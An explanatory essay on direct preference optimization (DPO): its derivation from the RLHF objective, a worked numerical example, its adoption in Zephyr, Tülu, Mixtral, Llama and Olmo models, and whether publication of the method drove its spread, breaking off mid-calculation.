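# Direct preference optimization as a test of whether publication spreads AI training methods

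## How DPO works and what its spread is meant to test

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training language models on human or AI judgments about which of two answers is better. Six researchers at Stanford University introduced it in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They showed that a developer could pursue the goal of the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. Hugging Face (a company that hosts and builds open machine-learning tools), the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit laboratory) and Meta later trained models with DPO.

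None of those developers had invented the method, so the history of DPO is a possible test of whether publishing a training method is enough to get other people to use it. The answer depends partly on the mathematics, which determines how much a reader could copy from the paper and how hard the same result would have been to find without it.

### Preference training before DPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Initial training on large text collections teaches the model to continue text rather than answer questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model that has had only this training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the name and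 then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A model that has had further training answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call all training after the initial stage post-training.

In 2022, most of the field followed a recipe from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its large language model from 2020, into a system named InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the team trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that about 40 contractors had written, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

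Good example answers are laborious to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so the team next collected preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts. They then used the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a person would prefer one to the other, so a lead of 2 points means a predicted preference of about 88%.

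In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm most used in published RLHF work when DPO appeared was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also needs a value function, another network that estimates how much reward to expect, so that it can compare each score with the expected one.

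A reward model only approximates human judgment from a limited set of comparisons. If training optimizes hard enough for its score, the language model drifts towards text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call over-optimization. To prevent this, researchers usually add a penalty for straying from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted such a penalty from the reward when they trained models to summarize posts. The InstructGPT team later applied it token by token.

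This last stage uses four networks: the model being trained, its reference model, the reward model and the value function. It also requires generating new text throughout. The process takes a lot of computation and is, by most accounts, unstable. DPO removes the reward model, the value function and the need to generate text during training.

### From the RLHF objective to a classification loss

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the model that solves

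$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference and leaves it less room to increase reward.

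Both terms are averages over answers drawn from $\pi$, so they fit under one expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution over answers,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

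The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the previous expression leaves, for each prompt, the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ minus $\log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on the model being trained, minimizing the expression means minimizing the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the exact solution of the RLHF problem.

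For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best model gives the better answer a probability of about 0.73 when $\beta=1$ and more than 0.9999 when $\beta=0.1$.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. As it stands it is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of exactly 100 tokens. The Stanford group's contribution was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

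$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \ell^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reward of an answer is now a log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the answer is under the optimal model than under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term still contains the hard-to-compute sum.

It disappears on contact with the Bradley–Terry model, a description of paired comparisons from 1952 on which reward models already rested. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is

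$$p(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y_c)}{\exp r(x,y_c)+\exp r(x,y_r)}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off two language models. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and asking it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

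$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big],\qquad \ell_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with the log-ratios in place of the scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality, provided that the reference model gives every answer some probability. Every reward has exactly one equivalent in log-ratio form, which differs from it at most by a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a quantity changes neither the preferences that a reward implies nor the best model under it.

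The equivalence with RLHF holds only for the ideal solution, though, and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices correctly and that the data are ample. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, while PPO generates and scores new ones throughout training. Training on the same preference pairs with DPO and with PPO will generally produce different models.

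### One preference pair, worked through

This example uses one preference pair partway through training, with $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original paper. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the numbers are large and negative.

| Answer | Log-probability under the model | Log-probability under the reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 |
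| Rejected | −55 | −50 | −5 |

Training has made the chosen answer about 7 times as likely as it was and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. The gap between the two changes in log-probability is $2-(-5)=7$, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a scaled margin of 0.7. The implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.7)\approx 0.67$, and the loss is $-\log 0.67\approx 0.40$. When training began, the model and the reference were the same, so the margin was 0, the implied probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.69.

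The gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is larger the more wrong the implied preference still is. For this pair the weight is $\sigma(-0.7)\approx 0.33$. It was 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.67 if the margin had the opposite sign. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could leave a model repeating a single word.

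At $\beta=0.5$, which the DPO paper used for summarization, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 3.5, an implied preference of 0.97 and a loss of 0.03. Further training on the pair would change the model almost not at all, and the model would stop moving away from the reference much sooner.

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the answer that people preferred. If the chosen answer had fallen from −42 to −44 and the rejected one from −50 to −59, the gap would again be 7 and the loss again 0.40. Lambert reports that both probabilities often do fall during DPO training, the rejected one further. The lost probability has to go to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data. He says the practical effect is not well understood.

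Little has to be transmitted for DPO to spread. The original paper prints the loss as a short function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. A developer who can already run SFT needs only that function, a set of preference pairs and a second copy of the model to serve as the reference. Because the reference model never changes, the developer can compute its log-probabilities once in advance and doesn't have to keep it in memory during training.

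### Three routes to a developer

A developer may have come to use DPO in several ways. In the publication route, a developer adopts a method because it read the public paper or used material released with the paper, such as code. A clear example is an engineer who copies the loss function from the paper's appendix.

On the people route, a developer takes up a method because someone who knew it joined, visited or advised the team. RLHF shows how easily this happens. A first-page note in the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) records that two of its authors had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, Amanda Askell for the rival lab Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. Anthropic's use of RLHF is therefore weak evidence of what outsiders can learn from a paper.

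Convergence means that developers reach the same or an equivalent method independently, and so would have had it without the publication. Post-training has at least one reported case. According to Lambert, the teams behind Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) and SmolLM 3 (Hugging Face) "concurrently and independently" arrived at the same recipe for preference data in 2025. They took the chosen answers from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and the rejected answers from a very small one. Lambert worked at the Allen Institute, so his account is partly an insider's, and both teams had access to the same free models, which makes the coincidence less surprising. Still, a believer in convergence would expect to see such events often.

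The routes can overlap. An engineer may hear about DPO from a friend at Stanford, read the paper, and later get the training to work with settings that a new colleague brings. In such a case, publication and people both contributed, and the adoption can't be cleanly attributed to one or the other.

The publication and people routes describe how DPO actually reached a developer, while convergence is largely a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Convergence can therefore be true even of a developer that learned of DPO from the paper. A citation in a technical report is good evidence for the publication route, but it doesn't show whether the same team would have worked out the loss on its own a few months later.

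### What a developer would have lacked without the paper

To isolate the effect of publication, "without the paper" has to mean that the Stanford group derived the same loss but kept it to themselves or told only a few contacts, not that they never worked on the problem. The method could then still spread through the people who knew it.

Given that comparison, one possible claim is that a developer would have lacked DPO itself, meaning this particular loss. This claim is the easiest to support, because it fails only if someone else would have derived the same formula. It is also the least important, because a developer cares more about the trained model than the formula.

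A more demanding question is whether the developer would have lacked any equivalent, and the answer depends on what counts as equivalent. If any method that pursues the RLHF objective counts, a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability) already using PPO had an equivalent before DPO existed. If only another direct alignment algorithm counts, meaning a method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model and reinforcement learning loop, there are fewer candidates. There was at least one, SLiC-HF, which Lambert notes came out before DPO and did not catch on.

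The answer may also vary by developer. Without DPO, a small team in 2023 with no reinforcement learning system and no budget to build one might have done no preference training. Lambert says DPO's main effect was to lower this barrier to entry. He also recalls that many companies then doubted they needed RLHF, which suggests that for some of them the realistic alternative to DPO was to stop after SFT.

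The remaining possibility is that the developer would have had DPO or an equivalent anyway, but later. Suppose a team trained with DPO in November 2023 because it had read the paper, and some other group would have published the same loss in May 2024. The paper then gave that team the method six months early. Six months has some value in a field where a leading model can look dated within a year, but saying that the team got the method sooner is a far weaker claim than saying that it owed the method to publication. Estimates of the delay will be rough, and they rest mainly on dates and on the work that other groups had under way.

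### Why a method from outside the labs looks like a useful test

When a method begins inside a frontier lab, the effect of publishing it is hard to separate from the other reasons it comes into use. The lab that invented it can use it without needing the paper. Staff take it to new employers, as InstructGPT's researchers did. Competitors may also adopt it because they have seen the product succeed. ChatGPT did more than any publication to persuade other companies that RLHF was worth the effort.

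DPO looks like a cleaner test of whether publication spreads methods. The paper lists no affiliation with any company that trains frontier models, and it acknowledges funding from university programmes and the US Office of Naval Research. Rafailov and colleagues released it in May 2023, without a famous product, and presented it that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so anyone could have read it. Its distinctive name and formula make the method fairly easy to recognize in the technical reports of those who used it. If a method with these origins reached large developers, the paper is an obvious possible explanation.

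The same features weaken the test in other ways. DPO fits into a few lines of code, which makes it about the easiest kind of method to spread by publication, so its success would not show that a technique depending on months of unwritten know-how can be learned from a paper. Somebody else might also have found DPO, since it takes only a short derivation from a known formula. The method could have spread through the friends, former students and consulting work that university researchers have in industry, whatever affiliations the paper lists. And a closed lab, which releases neither its model weights nor a full account of its training, may use DPO or ignore it without telling anyone.

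DPO also drew on work from the labs. Rafailov and colleagues took their objective from published RLHF work, much of it OpenAI's. Their summarization experiments used human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had gathered at OpenAI, and their dialogue experiments used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had released. Earlier papers and datasets had therefore already spread the problem, and part of the means to solve it, from the labs to university researchers before those researchers published a method that the labs could take up.

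## Who adopted DPO, from Zephyr to the models of 2026

The best-documented uses of DPO are by Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI, Meta and the French company Mistral AI. The earliest came five months after the Stanford paper and the latest about two and a half years after it. In that time, DPO went from the last step in training a small open model to a main part of training Meta's Llama 3, and then to a secondary method used alongside reinforcement learning.

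### Zephyr-7B

Researchers working on open models argued about DPO through the summer of 2023 and waited for someone to train a notable model with it. Lambert recalls the wait in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, and names Zephyr-7B, which Hugging Face released in October 2023, as the first DPO model to make a real impression.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built Zephyr from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted to turn it into a chat assistant without paying human annotators. The procedure they describe in *Zephyr* follows InstructGPT's stages, but stronger language models do the work that OpenAI's contractors did.

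For SFT, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a public dataset of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. A model trained on all of it used faulty capitalization and tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out unhelpful replies and kept about 200,000 conversations. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The team used the best-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and the task easier.

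In the DPO stage, the team trained the final model for three passes over the pairs, with $\beta=0.1$. Each experiment ran on 16 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips and typically took two to four hours. The team's main argument for the approach was that it needed few resources. It required no human annotation and, unlike PPO, did not generate new text during training.

Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B mainly on two benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to questions and follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage the model wins. Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr-7B won 90.6% of comparisons and Llama2-Chat-70B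 won 92.7%, a difference within two standard deviations.

The MT-Bench result was partly due to the base model, which was already strong for its size. Mistral AI's own chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.84, almost level with the much larger Llama model. To isolate DPO's contribution, the Hugging Face team trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one pass over the data at each stage.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
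|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Adding DPO to SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36, while adding more SFT on the same answers that DPO treated as chosen lowered it by 0.45. (Tunstall and colleagues describe the extra SFT as having no impact, but both of its scores fell.) The difference suggests that the gain came from the contrast between better and worse answers, not simply from seeing more good ones.

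On AlpacaEval, one pass of DPO added 0.42 points, well within the reported uncertainty of 1.22. The released model did better because it had three passes. It also started from a single pass of SFT, and the full DPO stage raised its score from 6.64 to 7.34 on MT-Bench and from about 86% to 91% on AlpacaEval.

DPO alone did badly because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. In one sample it answers a question correctly and then prints formatting markers over and over instead of stopping. A developer who wanted to copy Zephyr therefore still needed a good SFT stage.

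The four-way comparison doesn't include PPO. The paper's closest PPO baseline is Xwin-LM 7B, whose developers used PPO with AI preferences. It scored 6.19 on MT-Bench, but it is based on Llama 2 instead of Mistral 7B, so its gap with Zephyr may have little to do with the algorithm.

GPT-4 both rated the training pairs and graded the trained model, and Tunstall and colleagues list its bias as a judge as their main limitation. They did not address safety, and they found Zephyr much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding. In one of their hand-picked samples, a startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gives the total as $16,000, and the DPO model correctly gives $12,000. When the user adds a third year at half the previous amount, the DPO model correctly works out the extra $2,000 but still gives the total as $12,000.

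### Tülu 2 and Mixtral

The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used Zephyr's recipe on larger models a month later. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe Tülu 2, a family of models they built on Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They say they chose DPO because it was simple to implement. They took their preference data and settings, including an unusually low learning rate, from Zephyr and were surprised that the settings worked at every size. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips.

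Lambert is an author of both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers, which share a recipe. He wrote in Interconnects that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model was the first in his career to succeed on the first run. Ivison and colleagues called it the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale.

Their results before and after DPO show that the benefit varied a good deal. TydiQA, the last column, tests question answering in several languages.

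| Tülu 2 model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70 billion | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

AlpacaEval scores rose at every size, and at 70 billion parameters the model reached GPT-4's level. Scores for factual knowledge and reasoning barely changed. Multilingual performance fell severely in the two larger models, and Ivison and colleagues attribute this to mostly English training data. Across their seven main benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model's average fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Its answers on AlpacaEval also grew about 40% longer, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to favour long answers.

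The smallest Tülu 2 model had the same number of parameters as Zephyr, the same preference data and nearly identical DPO settings, but it scored more than a point lower on MT-Bench, and DPO did not improve its score there. On ToxiGen, which prompts models to produce hateful text, Zephyr did so in 64% of cases and the small Tülu 2 model in 0.5%. The base model and the SFT data evidently had a large effect on the results of the same DPO recipe. Ivison and colleagues left a comparison with PPO at scale to future work.

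Around the time of the Tülu 2 release, Lambert had not heard of any company that offered a DPO-trained model through a commercial interface. He knew of at least one that had tried the method and decided against it. But on 11 December 2023, Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Its announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), says the company optimized the model with SFT and DPO "for careful instruction following". The company reports an MT-Bench score of 8.30, which it describes as the best for an open model and comparable to GPT-3.5.

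Mixtral is important to this history because Mistral AI was a commercial developer that trained its own base models. The company used Mixtral 8x7B behind one of its paid services, though the announcement doesn't specify whether that was the Instruct version. The announcement establishes that Mistral AI used DPO but doesn't explain why the company preferred it to other methods. It also gives no score from before the DPO stage, so readers can't tell how much DPO contributed to the model's score of 8.30.

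### Llama 3

Meta, the largest adopter, used PPO before DPO. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, which traces how developers' training procedures changed from 2022 onwards, Lambert and Timbers (2026) summarize the training of Llama 2 (July 2023) as SFT followed by several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the model to imitate it.

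On 18 April 2024, Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024) says their post-training combined SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Interconnects' *Llama 3* notes that DPO was the only one of these methods Meta had not used for Llama 2. Meta credits PPO and DPO with large improvements in reasoning and coding, but did not separate DPO's contribution from PPO's. According to Meta, a model can sometimes produce a correct line of reasoning but fail to select it, and training on preference rankings teaches it to select correctly.

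In July, Meta published a full account of the Llama 3 family along with a 405-billion-parameter model. The company had dropped PPO and now trained the models in six rounds, each ending with DPO.

In each round, annotators first held new conversations with Meta's models and, at each turn, compared answers from two different models. They marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and could edit it to improve it. Meta used only pairs marked significantly better or better for preference training. It then trained a reward model on all the suitable pairs gathered so far. For each prompt, the best recent chat model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and the reward model selected one. Meta used the selected answers, along with other examples, for SFT, and then applied DPO mainly to the newest preference pairs. The best of the resulting models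 supplied answers for the next round.

Zephyr learned from a fixed set of answers, but Meta's newest pairs came from its own best models of the previous round, so they were closer to what the model in training would write. Repeating this six times gave Meta some of the benefit of PPO's freshly generated text without reinforcement learning. It also required continuing human annotation that few other developers could have afforded.

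Meta still trained a reward model, although DPO is supposed to make one unnecessary. Lambert and Timbers point out that Meta used it only to filter answers. Using DPO let Meta skip the reinforcement learning loop.

Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways. One was to ignore formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta found that including them could make a model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause.

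The other change was to add an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big].$$

The added term addresses a problem with the DPO loss, which can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the answer that people preferred. If two models have the same DPO loss, training now favours the one more likely to write that answer. Meta reported that the term helped to stabilize training and preserve the right format.

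Meta's account is also the most prominent statement from a large developer that DPO beat PPO, the established alternative. Meta said it had explored PPO and similar algorithms but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Meta gave no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO.

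Ease of organization mattered too. Meta said it wanted a relatively simple procedure because more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Interconnects' *A recipe for frontier model post-training* quotes a member of the Llama 3 post-training team, who said that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best and made results reproducible. Separate groups could work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same loop. With many people working on one model, Meta may have valued this as much as the savings in computation.

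### DPO alongside reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute kept DPO but no longer used it as the last stage of training. *Tulu 3* (November 2024) lists models that the institute released after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and rewards the model for correct ones. The institute applied this sequence to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Because it released the intermediate versions, anyone can test a model immediately before and after DPO.

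In this arrangement, DPO handles general preferences, and reinforcement learning handles tasks with answers that a program can check. This kind of reinforcement learning soon became much more important. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning ability came mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Lambert and Timbers' outline, DeepSeek's earlier V3, from December 2024, had gone from SFT to reinforcement learning with no DPO stage, so not every major open developer had adopted DPO even at the height of its popularity.

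Meta reversed the order in Llama 4. *The Llama 4 herd*, published on 5 April 2025, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. "Online" means the model keeps generating new answers as it trains. Meta says that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and makes the model less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For Maverick, its general-purpose Llama 4 model, Meta removed more than half of the SFT data because it was too easy. Meta used DPO at the end to handle "corner cases related to model response quality".

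Nine months earlier, Meta had said that DPO performed better than PPO. The two statements are compatible, because the 2024 comparison stressed instruction following, while the 2025 warning was about reasoning and the effect of using DPO before a large reinforcement learning stage. Still, DPO went from being the main way of learning from preferences in all six rounds of Llama 3's post-training to being a finishing step in Llama 4.

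The Allen Institute stayed closer to its earlier design. Lambert and Timbers date Olmo 3 to December 2025 and describe it as an update of the Tülu 3 recipe for reasoning models, again with SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The released materials confirm the DPO stage. *WildTrace* (2026), an October paper on detecting which texts a developer used in training, repeats the stages of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version in its experiments, using the institute's datasets. Its DPO run took one pass over the preference data on eight GPUs. Hugging Face was also still building preference pairs in 2025, for SmolLM 3, using the recipe that Lambert says its team and the Olmo 3 team found independently.

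The table brings the dated uses together. A dash marks releases for which the cited sources don't supply a specific reason.

| Developer | Model | Date | How it used DPO | Stated reason or purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Zephyr-7B | October 2023 | Final stage, after SFT | No human annotation or new text during training | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Final stage, after SFT | Simple to implement | Ivison and colleagues |
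| Mistral AI | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | December 2023 | With SFT | Careful instruction following | Mistral AI |
| Meta | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | April 2024 | With SFT, rejection sampling and PPO | Better reasoning and coding, credited jointly to PPO and DPO | Meta |
| Meta | Llama 3, up to 405 billion | July 2024 | After SFT in each of six rounds, without PPO | Less compute and better results than PPO | Meta's own account; stages also in Lambert and Timbers |
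| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Between SFT and RLVR | — | *Tulu 3* |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Light final stage, after online reinforcement learning | Corner cases in response quality | Meta |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Between SFT and RLVR | — | Lambert and Timbers; *WildTrace* |

### The models of 2026

None of the 2026 training recipes that Lambert and Timbers outlined in June has a separate DPO stage. The recipes cover six models: Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (January), Zhipu's GLM-5 (February), DeepSeek V4 (April), and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June).

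Three of the six rely on a newer technique, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer trains several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for coding, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single general model, the student, then answers prompts from all these areas. For each answer, training moves the student's token probabilities closer to the relevant specialist's by minimizing the KL divergence between them. Xiaomi used about six specialists for MiMo Flash v2, and DeepSeek and Nvidia each used more than ten.

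As with DPO, one attraction of the method is that the final model learns without its own reinforcement learning loop. But the student learns from text it has just written, and the specialist gives guidance on every token, whereas DPO uses a single judgment about each pair of finished answers. Lambert and Timbers attribute the method's rise partly to the cost of reinforcement learning and to conflicts between skills when a developer trains them all in one run. Separate teams can also work on separate specialists, much as Meta's groups worked in parallel on Llama 3.

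The other three models depend on reinforcement learning more directly. Moonshot AI followed SFT with reinforcement learning on text and images together. Zhipu ran separate stages for reasoning, agentic tasks (in which a model takes a series of actions) and general use. Microsoft trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, combined them through SFT on their output, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

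These outlines show that DPO was no longer a headline stage by the first half of 2026, but they don't establish that developers had stopped using it. A one-line summary could easily omit a light finishing step like the one in Llama 4, a model that Lambert and Timbers don't include. They also say that Xiaomi trained its specialists with "older style post-training recipes", which could have included DPO, since the outline doesn't break that stage down. Olmo 3, from December 2025, is the latest fully open model documented to have used DPO as a full stage, and researchers were still running that stage in the *WildTrace* experiments, published in October 2026.

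## The case that publication drove the uptake

Five months after a university group posted DPO online, Hugging Face had trained a well-known model with it, using a team that included none of the method's authors. Other developers, including Meta, followed over the next year. The simplest explanation is that their engineers read the paper and used the method it described.

### The argument from outside origin

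When a lab's own method spreads, departing staff may have carried it to other labs, as may have happened with Anthropic's use of RLHF. DPO came from Stanford, and none of its six authors appears on the author list of either the Zephyr or the Tülu 2 paper. As far as those lists show, neither team got the method by hiring one of its inventors.

People who leave a lab also take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which settings fail and how a large training run behaves. The Stanford group had little such knowledge to share at the scale some adopters needed. Rafailov and colleagues reported tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters. The largest Tülu 2 model has 70 billion and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, so their developers had to find out for themselves how DPO behaved at those sizes.

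The paper also suited developers with limited resources. Ideally, a developer's own SFT model generates pairs of answers and people compare them. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to prefer public preference data and explained how to use it. The reference model should be the SFT model that generated the answers or, if that is unavailable, a model the developer first trains to imitate the chosen answers. Developers could follow these instructions without contacting the researchers at Stanford.

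The adopters' reports contain signs of copying. The papers on Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 all credit the Stanford work and use its name for the method. Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1 is the original default. For Llama 3, Meta built its loss on the published one, ignoring formatting tokens and adding an SFT term. A team that had worked out the method independently would probably have called it something else and might have used a slightly different formula.

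The timing also supports this case. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that when the paper came out, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most supposedly aligned open models had only had SFT. So people already wanted a simpler method before May 2023, but all the documented uses of DPO came later. Lambert adds that it took until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. That delay is short enough to link the models to the paper, but it also suggests that most readers needed more than the paper to train a good model.

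DPO's university origin is weaker evidence that publication drove its uptake than it first appears, because researchers often leave universities for industry. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) reports that new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry in 2011, but that nearly 70% chose industry by 2020. Many people could therefore bring a university's method to industry, even if its inventors stay. Whether any of them did so for DPO depends on its inventors' ties to the adopters.

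### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how far outside origin can take the argument. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The calculation also needs explanations that exclude one another, so the three routes have to take a stricter form here:

- Publication: adopters got DPO from the public paper and would otherwise have gone without it, or any equivalent, for a long time.
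- People: personal contact carried DPO to its adopters, and the paper alone would not have done so.
- Convergence: adopters would soon have had DPO or an equivalent even if the Stanford group had kept its work private.

Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. The next step is to estimate how likely the observed record would be under each one. In that record, several teams that included none of the paper's authors used the method within months and credited the paper.

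The record would be surprising if the method had spread through personal contact, because the method should then have appeared first where the authors and their associates work. We therefore assume a probability of 0.1 for the record under that explanation. The record is fairly likely if the method spread through publication, but not certain, because readers ignore many good papers, so we assume a probability of 0.6.

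Convergence also gets 0.6, because groups that would have found DPO on their own would have left the same citations as groups that never could have. Suppose three other groups would have derived the same loss by early 2024. Once the Stanford paper was out, they would have had no reason to finish the work, since copying a published formula and citing its source is easier than deriving it.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the record under that hypothesis and divides each product by their total, here about 0.433, so that the results sum to one.

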